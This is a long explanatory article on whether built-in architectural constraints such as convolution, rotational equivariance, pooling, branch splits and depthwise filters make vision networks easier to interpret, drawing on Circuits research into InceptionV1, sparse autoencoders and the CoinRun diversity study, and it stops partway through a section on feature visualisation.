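# Do strong architectural priors make vision models more interpretable?

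## What are architectural priors, and what would count as a clearer representation?

A vision model is a neural network that takes the pixels of an image as input and produces an answer about the image, such as the name of the object in it. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called the layer's activations, become the next layer's inputs. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, we don't know beforehand what the activations in the middle of a trained network will represent, and interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out.

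An architectural prior is a constraint, fixed by a network's design before training, on what the network can compute or easily learn. Machine-learning researchers more often call this an "inductive bias". *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a tutorial on choosing architectures for mathematical data, explains inductive bias as structural assumptions built into the set of possible functions before training. It seems natural to expect a network with more built-in structure to be easier to understand, because fewer computations are possible inside it. Researchers have tested this less than one might think. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, observe that more than a decade of work on explaining vision models went almost entirely into building and comparing methods, with little study of how interpretable the models are.

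### Convolution

The simplest starting point is the fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input through a separate weight. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) describes its built-in assumptions as very weak, since any input can combine with any other. The layer has no information about which pixels are next to each other, so it would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

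A convolutional layer, the defining part of a convolutional neural network (CNN), applies the same small filters at every position of the image. For a 3×3 filter the formula is

yᵢ(p) = bᵢ + Σ wᵢₖ(d) · xₖ(p + d)

Here xₖ(p) is the value of input channel k at position p (a colour image has three channels), yᵢ(p) is the value of output channel i at the same position, and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. The sum runs over all input channels k and the nine offsets d in the 3×3 window. Each output therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood, a constraint called locality. The weights w depend on the offset d but not on the position p, so the layer uses the same weights everywhere, which is called weight sharing.

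A layer that turns a 32×32 colour image into 64 channels of the same height and width has 3,072 inputs and 65,536 outputs. If the layer is fully connected, it needs a weight for every pair of input and output, which is 3,072 × 65,536 weights. Locality cuts this by a factor of about 114, because each output depends on only 27 inputs, a 3×3 patch in three colour channels. Weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024, because the same weights are used at all 1,024 positions.

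| Layer from 32×32×3 to 32×32×64 | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 201,326,592 | 65,536 | 201,392,128 |
| 3×3 windows, separate weights at each position | 1,769,472 | 65,536 | 1,835,008 |
| 3×3 convolution | 1,728 | 64 | 1,792 |

Weight sharing has a consequence that bears directly on interpretation. Write T for the operation that shifts an image by t pixels, so that (Tx)(p) = x(p − t), and put the shifted image into the formula. The sum becomes Σ w(d) · x(p − t + d), which is exactly what the layer produced at position p − t before the shift. So for a convolutional layer f,

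f(Tx) = T f(x)

This property is called translation equivariance. When the image shifts, the activations shift with it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive it for a single layer and note that it also holds for a stack of layers. In general, the output may transform differently from the input, and invariance is the special case in which the output does not change at all. Each channel in a CNN applies one detector across the whole image, so someone who works out what it detects in the top left corner also knows what it detects everywhere else. This is why "unit", for a convolutional layer, usually means a whole channel. In a fully connected layer, detectors for the same edge in two places are different units, and training has to form each one separately.

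The guarantee fails near the borders of the image, where the window runs off the edge, so *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) calls ordinary CNNs only approximately equivariant. It also does not extend to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, and then rotating the output. An ordinary CNN can therefore treat rotations consistently only if it learns rotated copies of its filters. Their networks have these copies by design because they apply each filter in several orientations, and *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) applies the same idea to changes of colour. Locality also weakens with depth. Two 3×3 layers cover a 5×5 window and ten cover 21×21, so a unit late in the network may depend on much of the image.

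Convolution is a hard constraint because no amount of training data can undo it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) contrasts such constraints with soft biases, which make some solutions easier to reach without excluding any. Soft biases can also come from a network's starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) gave networks with different architectures starting weights tuned in advance for fast learning, and the differences between them shrank or, in some cases, disappeared. Two trained networks with different architectures may therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with architecture.

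### The vision transformer

The main alternative to the CNN, the vision transformer (ViT), has far fewer built-in spatial assumptions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the ViT, which cuts an image into square patches. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A linear map turns the 768 numbers in each patch into a vector, also of length 768 in the "Base" model, and the network adds a learned vector for the patch's position in the image. Another vector, the classification token, collects information from the patches, and the network predicts the label from its final state.

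The patch vectors then pass through twelve identical blocks, each with two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between patches. Three weight matrices turn every patch vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one patch's query with another patch's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives a score for the pair. A softmax function converts a patch's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the patch receives the weighted sum of all the values. Each block runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. A patch in one corner can therefore receive information from the opposite corner in the first block, and the amount depends on the image's content. The second step is a small fully connected network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each patch vector separately with the same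 weights.

Each step adds its output to the patch vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of small language models, calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the steps so far, so an analyst can split it into contributions. But its individual coordinates have no special status. Normalisation steps aside, one could rotate every vector in the stream, and the weight matrices to match, without changing the network's behaviour. In a CNN, a rotation would change the result, because a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each channel separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such layers as having a privileged basis, which encourages features to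 line up with single units. It includes convolutional units and the hidden neurons of a transformer's MLPs in this group, but not the residual stream. A study that compares the channels of a CNN with the coordinates of a residual stream is therefore comparing different kinds of things, and it may find the transformer less readable only because it examined coordinates that features have no particular reason to line up with.

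ViTs have some spatial priors. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the MLP layers are local and translation-equivariant, while attention is global, and that apart from cutting the image into patches, the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from scratch. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that cutting and embedding the patches is equivalent to a strided convolution, and that the stride breaks equivariance to small shifts. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removes the patches and treats every pixel as a separate input, with no prior information about its place in the grid.

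Researchers can measure how equivariant a trained network is. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) shifted 2,000 ImageNet photographs diagonally by 1 to 32 pixels and compared four CNNs with a ViT and an MLP-Mixer, which uses MLPs in place of attention. The ViT and the Mixer were less equivariant than the CNNs in their early and middle layers, as their designs would suggest.

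### Structure added for the reader

Engineers adopted convolution because it saves parameters and makes better use of data. Any gain in interpretability is a by-product. Other designs add structure to make the network easier to inspect. A concept layer forces the prediction to pass through a list of human-named properties, such as "striped" or "has wings". A prototype network classifies an image by its similarity to stored examples. An additive network computes its output as a sum of separate terms that a person can examine one at a time.

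*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes semantic constraints, which prescribe what features mean, from structural ones such as sparsity, which only restrict the form of the computation. A concept layer, which is a semantic constraint, cannot reveal a feature nobody listed, and it loses accuracy when the list omits something relevant. Structural constraints let the network form its own features, which someone then has to interpret.

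Even when engineers design a network's layers to follow the steps of a known algorithm, ordinary training may move the weights to values with no clear relation to it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an interpretation that holds for every setting of the weights from one that identifies the algorithm a particular set of weights carries out. It proposes starting from weights that implement the algorithm exactly and limiting how far training can move them. The gap between the two kinds of interpretation is much wider for convolution, because applying the same filter everywhere does not determine what the filter detects.

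### Four senses of "clearer"

People who call one network more interpretable than another may have any of several properties in mind, and these can come apart.

One sense in which a representation can be clearer is that each unit stands for a single thing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a CNN that classifies photographs, and found some units that respond to curves of a particular orientation and apparently to little else. They also described a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. They also make the connections between units harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can consider separately.

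A leading explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether in one unit or across many. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present also registers at about 31% strength in the directions of its two neighbours. This interference does little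 harm as long as features rarely occur together. It is less certain that superposition explains the mixed units in real networks. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which mixed units formed even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own.

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to look for directions instead of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths:

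‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The resulting features often have a single recognisable meaning, unlike the original units. But they depend on the SAE's settings, and Barez and colleagues list duplicated features and differences between training runs among the known failures.

A second kind of clarity is that a simple linear formula can recover a property from the activations. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen activations. A probe can succeed even when individual units respond to more than one property. Suppose a layer has two units and stores "red" as their sum and "round" as their difference. Both units respond to both properties, so a person inspecting them one at a time can't tell the properties apart, but a probe can recover each one perfectly. A probe's success shows that the information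 is present, but not whether the network uses it.

Attribution maps are meant to show how much each region of an image contributed to an output, but they can be unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its output. A map that highlights the dog in a picture of a dog is plausible, but if the network relied on the lawn, the map is unfaithful and arguably worse than no map. Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. They rely instead on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

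Finally, a network may be clear in the sense that a small circuit, a subset of its components and connections, carries out a given behaviour. The whole path from input to output has to be short enough to follow, whatever the individual units look like.

A design can help with one of these without helping with another. InceptionV1 is convolutional throughout, but one of its units responds to both cats and cars, and convolution applies that same filter at every position. A concept layer gives its units names, but an ordinary network usually computes those units from the pixels, and that network may still be opaque.

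### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experimenter can attribute a difference in clarity to the architecture only if the models have the same training data, training objective, size, and accuracy, and the interpretability tool was tuned with equal care for each.

The training objective and data can matter a great deal. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) extracted SAE features from six vision transformers and asked people to click where they expected each feature to appear in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, a Base-size ViT trained on labelled images scored 86. DINOv2, which is in the same size class but was trained without labels, scored 71, and SigLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 71.4. All three share the same basic design, so the 15-point gap comes largely from their training objectives and data. Size also had an effect,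 since a smaller ViT trained on labels scored 80.3.

Accuracy belongs on the list because a network that has failed to learn the hard cases has less to represent, and may look tidy for that reason alone. Accuracy is also hard to match. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size, but matched or beat them after pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images. An experimenter comparing such models could equalise the data or the accuracy, but not both. Better training recipes have since narrowed the gap on ImageNet alone, but using a different recipe for each architecture adds another variable.

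A test of interpretability can favour one architecture without anyone noticing. In a common test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. An earlier study using this test scored ResNet-50, a CNN, at 83% and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, at 80%. Colin and colleagues repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have left people guessing. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the ResNet and 53.6% for the ViT, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to. Relative to these baselines, the ViT does better than the ResNet, scoring 27 points above its baseline compared with 23. That four-point margin is weak evidence that the transformer is the clearer network. The difference between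 the baselines is better supported, because their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, and it is larger than the ResNet's original three-point lead.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image generators, avoids the problem by using a single architecture, because controlled comparison between architectures is "delicate". But interpretability studies often compare publicly released models, which tend to differ in several of these respects at once.

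## How much of the order found inside convolutional networks comes from the architecture?

Much of what researchers know about the inside of CNNs comes from one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In 2020 and 2021, a group working mostly at OpenAI published Circuits, a series of articles about the network, in the online journal Distill. They found readable patterns in the weights and families of units that differ only by a rotation, though they had expected a mess.

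The order inside InceptionV1 may come from convolution, but it may also come from the training data, more than a million photographs that have a great deal of order of their own. Inspecting a finished network can't separate these two causes. Researchers can separate them only by changing the design or the data, training again and seeing what differs inside.

### A curve detector, step by step

The best-studied units in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in an early layer called mixed3b, each of which responds to curves of a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying them for *Curve Detectors* (2020). The detectors emerge over several layers. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges at a particular angle. By the third convolutional layer, some units respond to small concentric curves and others to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. These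 units also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a side effect the researchers call an echo. The next layer, mixed3a, has more general curve detectors, which still have echoes. In mixed3b the echoes are gone, and the units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

The weights show how the last step works. A unit in mixed3b receives each channel of mixed3a through a 5×5 grid of weights. Olah and colleagues found that, between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc with the shape of the later unit's curve. The weights around the arc are close to zero or slightly negative. Any short piece of a large curve is a small curve running in much the same direction, so when a suitable curve appears in the image, the early detector is active at every position along the arc and its weighted activations add up to a large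 sum. Line detectors in mixed3a also contribute.

Early detectors of the opposite orientation connect through negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum. This probably also removes the echoes. If the early and late orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. InceptionV1 compresses the channels with a 1×1 convolution before applying the 5×5 filter. As a simplification, the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU in between.

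Cammarata tested one of the ten units by sorting more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each activated it. The groups separated cleanly by activation. The unit is active in only about 11% of cases, mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55%. Some of the rest contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, but 45% is a large share for a unit that the article describes as having no meaningful second function. Drawn curves gave cleaner results, and the best raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. However, barely visible changes to the drawings could move the activation by several standard deviations, which is a weakness.

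A stricter test is to build the mechanism from its description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, and its curve units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The description is therefore good enough to reproduce the behaviour, but it is incomplete because the ten units it covers leave gaps between their orientations. Units that respond to two curves at once fill some of these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later recovered more curve detectors with sparse autoencoders.

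Convolution accounts for part of this, since it supplies the 5×5 grid and applies it at every position, but nothing in the architecture makes the weights form an arc. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and some low-level features recurred in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. It also can't show how much of the order comes from the architecture, because all of these networks are convolutional and learned from natural photographs.

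### Ten units described as one

Convolution guarantees that a shifted image gives shifted activations, but it has no such guarantee for rotation. InceptionV1 nevertheless learned something close to one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, treat the ten curve detectors as rotated copies of a single detector. Number them from 0 to 9 by orientation, write cₖ(x) for the activation of number k at some position in image x, and let R rotate the image around that position by one step. Then, approximately,

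cₖ₊₁(Rx) = cₖ(x)

with number 9 followed by number 0. The weights have the same symmetry. If T is the operation that rotates a unit into the next member of its family, and rotates positions to match, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

where W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b. Suppose two successive layers each have ten rotated detectors. There are 100 pairs of units, each with its own grid of weights. If the symmetry were exact, only the angle between the two detectors would matter, and ten grids would be enough to describe all 100. The other 90 would be rotated versions of these.

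Circle detectors show why such families are useful. A circle contains curves of every orientation, each at a different position around the ring. The weights from the curve detectors to a circle detector follow this arrangement, so the circle detector responds about equally however the image is rotated. The same weight pattern occurs at several scales, with small-curve detectors feeding a small-circle detector and large-curve detectors feeding a large-circle detector in a later layer. In other families the members differ in colour, such as units that respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it.

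Ordinary convolution has no built-in rotational symmetry, so these rotated copies must come from training. The obvious source is the training photographs, which contain edges and curves at every angle. In the middle layers, where units begin to respond to parts of animals, rotated copies become less common and mirror images outnumber them. This fits the explanation, because dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down.

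The researchers also built the symmetry into a network loosely based on InceptionV1. By design, half its units came in 16 rotated copies and the other half were unaffected by rotation. In the trained network's version of mixed3b, they found counterparts of the natural curve detectors, as well as detectors for object boundaries and fur direction. This was a rough intervention on the architecture, since it involved a single untuned network with very poor accuracy and the researchers matched the features by eye.

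The result suggests that the two designs form much the same features, and that building in the symmetry helps by saving researchers work. In an ordinary CNN, they have to search the units for the families and may miss a member that is wired slightly differently. With the symmetry built in, the families are known beforehand and their members share weights exactly. Olah and colleagues hoped that the right design would make early vision about ten times simpler to understand. They compared this with convolution, which already lets researchers study one unit instead of the tens of thousands of shifted copies that a neuroscientist has to deal with in a brain.

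A network may lack a symmetry even when every layer is designed to have it. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, found that networks designed to be equivariant to rotation and reflection can learn to break these symmetries through subsampling, the step that keeps only some positions of a grid. If subsampling keeps every other position in a row of five, starting with the first, it keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, and flipping the row beforehand doesn't change which three are kept. In a row of six, it also keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, but after a flip it keeps what used to be positions 6, 4 and 2. A single extra pixel in the input can therefore turn an exact symmetry into an approximate one. The approximately symmetric networks also generalised significantly worse to transformations they had not seen in training. Anyone who relies on a built-in symmetry to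 interpret a network should check that it holds at the input size in use.

### Pooling and the bands in the last layer

In other cases, changing the architecture changed the network's internal structure. Many CNNs end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's grid of activations with its average. The classifier then receives the average strength of each feature but not its location.

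Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reported in *Weight Banding* that in networks with this step, the weights of the last convolutional layer form horizontal stripes so uniform that the researchers first took them for a bug. Within a unit's filter, the weights vary with height but hardly at all from left to right. The researchers suspected that the network was preserving information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard. To test this, they built a simplified CNN with a final 7×7 grid and 512 channels, then retrained it with one change at a time.

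| Change to the simplified network | Bands in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| All images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| No pooling before the classifier | None |
| Pooling along each row only | None, but clear bands one layer earlier |

Besides changing how information about position flows through the network, removing the pooling increased the classifier from about 0.5 million weights to 25 million, because it now had a separate weight for each of the 49 positions, and the network overfitted its training images. Pooling along rows only was a milder change that increased these weights sevenfold. It moved the bands to an earlier layer instead of removing them. This surprised the researchers, and their explanation does not obviously predict it.

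They then repeated the two main changes in three standard networks, trained from scratch. Rotating the images rotated the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling cannot be the only cause. Still, these are the best-controlled experiments in the Circuits series on the effect of a design choice. They suggest that the bands depend as much on the data as on the architecture, since pooling affects whether bands form and the photographs determine which way they run. The bands would presumably serve no purpose in a network trained on images with no consistent up and down.

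The bands are easy to see, but this doesn't necessarily make the network easier to understand. Petrov and colleagues could not say whether the bands are good or bad. If the network could carry information about position in some other way, the channels might be able to represent relations between features instead.

### Split layers

Some CNNs split a layer into branches, which process the same input separately before their outputs join. AlexNet had two branches in its first layers because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that one branch learned mostly black-and-white edge filters and the other mostly colour detectors. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) found similar sorting deeper inside InceptionV1, where each block has four branches.

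In mixed3b, the branch with 5×5 filters has 96 of the layer's 480 units but contains all 30 of the units related to curves, including the ten detectors described above. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than one in 10²⁰. In the layer before, the 5×5 branch has 32 of the 256 units and contains all nine that separate black-and-white from colour.

These figures rule out chance, but the branches also differ in filter size, and a larger filter may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, so if filter size were decisive, curves should be concentrated in the 5×5 branch of both. But the earlier layer's 5×5 branch specialises in colour. This argument is reasonable but rests on observation, and it would be stronger if someone had retrained InceptionV1 with the same filter size in every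 branch.

For the first layers, the evidence comes from retraining. The split between colour and black-and-white filters returned when the researchers retrained AlexNet, when they divided the early layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. With four branches, the filters also separated by how fine a pattern they respond to. One branch responded to fine black-and-white patterns, another to coarse colour patterns, and the other two fell in between.

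So a split in the design reliably produces a division of labour, but the grouping may exist without the split. Voss and colleagues took versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers are undivided and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of connection between units, to the sizes of the weights between those layers. The strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to follow how fine the visual detail is that the units detect. Colour units already connect mostly to other colour units, and a split gives each group its own branch. The researchers suggest that a feedback loop develops during training. The second layer of a branch builds its features from those in the first, which then favours more features of the same kind in the first layer. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*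 (2022) also traces the effect to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and reports that image generators with branches divide pictures of animals into meaningful channels such as fur.

If this is right, branches aid interpretation mainly by putting related units in a known location. They don't ensure that each unit has one meaning, and the sorting is not always clear. Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters in AlexNet's later layers and found it hard to rule out noise. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports specialisation in the 5×5 branches and one 1×1 branch of InceptionV1's later layers, but among features extracted with a sparse autoencoder instead of single units.

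### A few filter shapes, thousands of times over

In an ordinary convolution, each output channel has a separate spatial filter for every input channel, so a layer from 64 channels to 64 channels has 4,096 filters. Each filter determines both how much an input channel contributes to an output channel and in what spatial pattern. A depthwise-separable convolution handles these in two steps. First, it applies a separate spatial filter to each of the 64 input channels. Then a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position, using one weight for each pair of input and output channels.

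Depthwise convolutions, which isolate the spatial part, learn remarkably similar filters. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected millions of trained depthwise filters from various models and sorted them automatically by shape. The filters fell into a few main clusters, which resemble differences of Gaussians (a smooth bump minus a wider one) and their derivatives. Such filters blur an image, sharpen it or respond to edges. They occur at every depth, whereas the filters of ordinary CNNs have easily recognisable shapes mainly in the first layer.

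*Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) compared depthwise convolutions with ordinary and grouped ones in ready-made networks. Filters in the downsampling depthwise layers usually looked Gaussian, while the most prominent filters in ordinary and grouped convolutions did not necessarily. This suggests that the architecture contributes to the order, but the comparison is observational and the networks also differ in other ways.

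The interventions in this line of work test whether a small set of filter shapes is enough for a network to classify images accurately. In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (2024), Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues replaced the thousands of filters in ConvNeXt V2, a modern CNN, with the closest matches from a small set, and accuracy dropped slightly. They also started training with only eight distinct depthwise filters, which they kept frozen while training the other weights, and lost very little accuracy on ImageNet. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) argues that the filters in networks of this type naturally converge to eight shapes. On this account, most trained filters are close to ax + b, where x is one of the eight shapes and a and b are numbers that rescale and shift its values.

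*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) fitted each of the eight learned shapes with a formula for an idealised filter from scale-space theory, a branch of image analysis that studies pictures at different levels of blur. Networks that used these formulas in place of the learned filters did almost as well. The theory also suggests why such shapes might recur, since it derives Gaussians and their derivatives from general requirements on the first stage of any visual system. The particular training images seem to matter little, because *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* reports that frozen filters from models trained on different datasets still performed well after transfer.

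This is the strongest case here for an architectural prior that makes a component readable, but the component is narrow. Someone who knows that a deep channel passes through a Gaussian blur still doesn't know what the channel represents, because that depends on the 1×1 mixing steps. Eight fixed filters are almost sufficient, which implies that these steps and the rest of the network contain nearly everything specific to the task. The design separates the simple filtering from this more complicated computation, which still needs to be explained.

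### What data can do without the architecture

If photographs alone can produce the same order, a network with fewer built-in constraints should acquire some of it too. Olah and colleagues note that even fully connected networks trained on a visual task learn Gabor filters in their first layer. These are striped patterns that fade out around a centre, and the network learns them at many positions, angles and sizes. Each filter responds to only a small part of the image, so the network has learned locality even though every first-layer unit is connected to every pixel. It has not learned weight sharing, so anyone interpreting the network has to recognise thousands of near-copies as the same feature. Olah and colleagues mention these filters as background and don't report an experiment of their own.

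Vision transformers can learn the other half of the convolutional prior, translation equivariance, to a surprising degree. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured it with a tool from calculus. Let T_t shift an image by a distance t, apply the network f to the shifted image, and shift the result back. For an equivariant network the outcome is f(x) whatever the value of t, so its rate of change at t = 0,

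d/dt [ T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x) ]

is zero. The further the derivative is from zero, the less equivariant the network. Gruver and colleagues found that transformers can be more equivariant than CNNs after training, and that larger and more accurate models tend to be more equivariant whatever their architecture.

This study and the 2023 comparison described earlier measured different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict. The Lie derivative concerns vanishingly small shifts, while the 2023 study, which found a ViT less equivariant than four CNNs in its early and middle layers, moved images by one or more whole pixels. Convolution guarantees exact equivariance only for whole-pixel shifts, and pooling and strides weaken even that, so CNNs have less of an advantage on small shifts than their design suggests. Both studies compared trained models that differ in several ways, so neither shows what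 caused the transformers' equivariance. Gruver and colleagues suggest that training data and augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) may play a large part.

Learned equivariance is also less useful than built-in equivariance to someone interpreting a network. It describes how a representation behaves when the image moves, and a transformer can behave this way without having one channel per detector.

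Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of the data's influence in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained CNNs with five convolutional layers to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They kept the architecture fixed and varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000, training two networks for each number. Two of the researchers then independently judged eight features per network on whether each consistently picked out the same objects and whether its influence on the network's prediction of success made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks and, for the judgements, over both researchers.

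| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8% to 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% to 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0% to 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8% to 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8% to 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0% to 90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0% to 96.3% |

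All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the gap in interpretability doesn't come from a failure to learn the training task. Networks trained on few levels could memorise them, and their features often responded to irrelevant background objects. Hilton and colleagues propose the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Consistent with the hypothesis, the researchers found clear features mainly in the third convolutional layer, which locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures that were hard to decipher.

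The scoring was crude. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had been trained on, and they stopped scoring once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis highly unproven. Even so, an increase from below 20% to above 80% is too large to be noise, and the architecture cannot explain it. It is uncertain whether diversity itself matters or only the ability to handle new levels, because the two increased together.

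At least some of the readable features also affected the agent's play. When the researchers edited the weights of their main network to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised that share to 32.2%, so the network had other ways of detecting them that the researchers had not identified.

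The CoinRun network's architecture also affected how interpretable it was. The researchers had simplified an existing architecture to make it easier to interpret, and the change that seemed to help most was using five convolutional layers instead of twelve. This concentrated the object features in a single layer, whereas before they had been spread over several and mixed with less readable ones. The researchers give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the effect relative to that of diversity is unknown.

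It is also unclear how much of this applies to today's CNNs. Barez and colleagues suggest in their survey that the locality of convolution may make CNN circuits naturally more modular than those of transformers, but add that large-scale studies of superposition, features and circuits in modern CNNs "remain limited". The research on depthwise filters covers recent designs such as ConvNeXt, but it catalogues the filters without tracing circuits through them. Most of the circuits traced in detail are still from InceptionV1, published in 2015.

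## Does feature visualisation work better on convolutional networks?

Researchers who studied the units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, relied heavily on feature visualisation, which produces a synthetic picture of what a unit responds to. The pictures are often striking for this network but mostly noise for vision transformers. Convolution may not explain this difference, because the procedure also works poorly on newer CNNs and researchers had refined it mainly on InceptionV1.

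### How the method works

Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If a(x) is the unit's activation on an image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. For a convolutional channel, a(x) is usually the average activation over all positions. The search starts from random noise. At each step, the computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. This is gradient ascent, and the network's weights stay fixed.

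Without the penalty, the result usually looks like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. A 224×224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in activation. The same sensitivity allows for adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) connects the two problems and reviews the usual remedies.

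The oldest remedies penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step. These remove noise, but also fine detail such as edges. Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so the search maximises the average activation over many altered copies. This disfavours patterns that produce high activation only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

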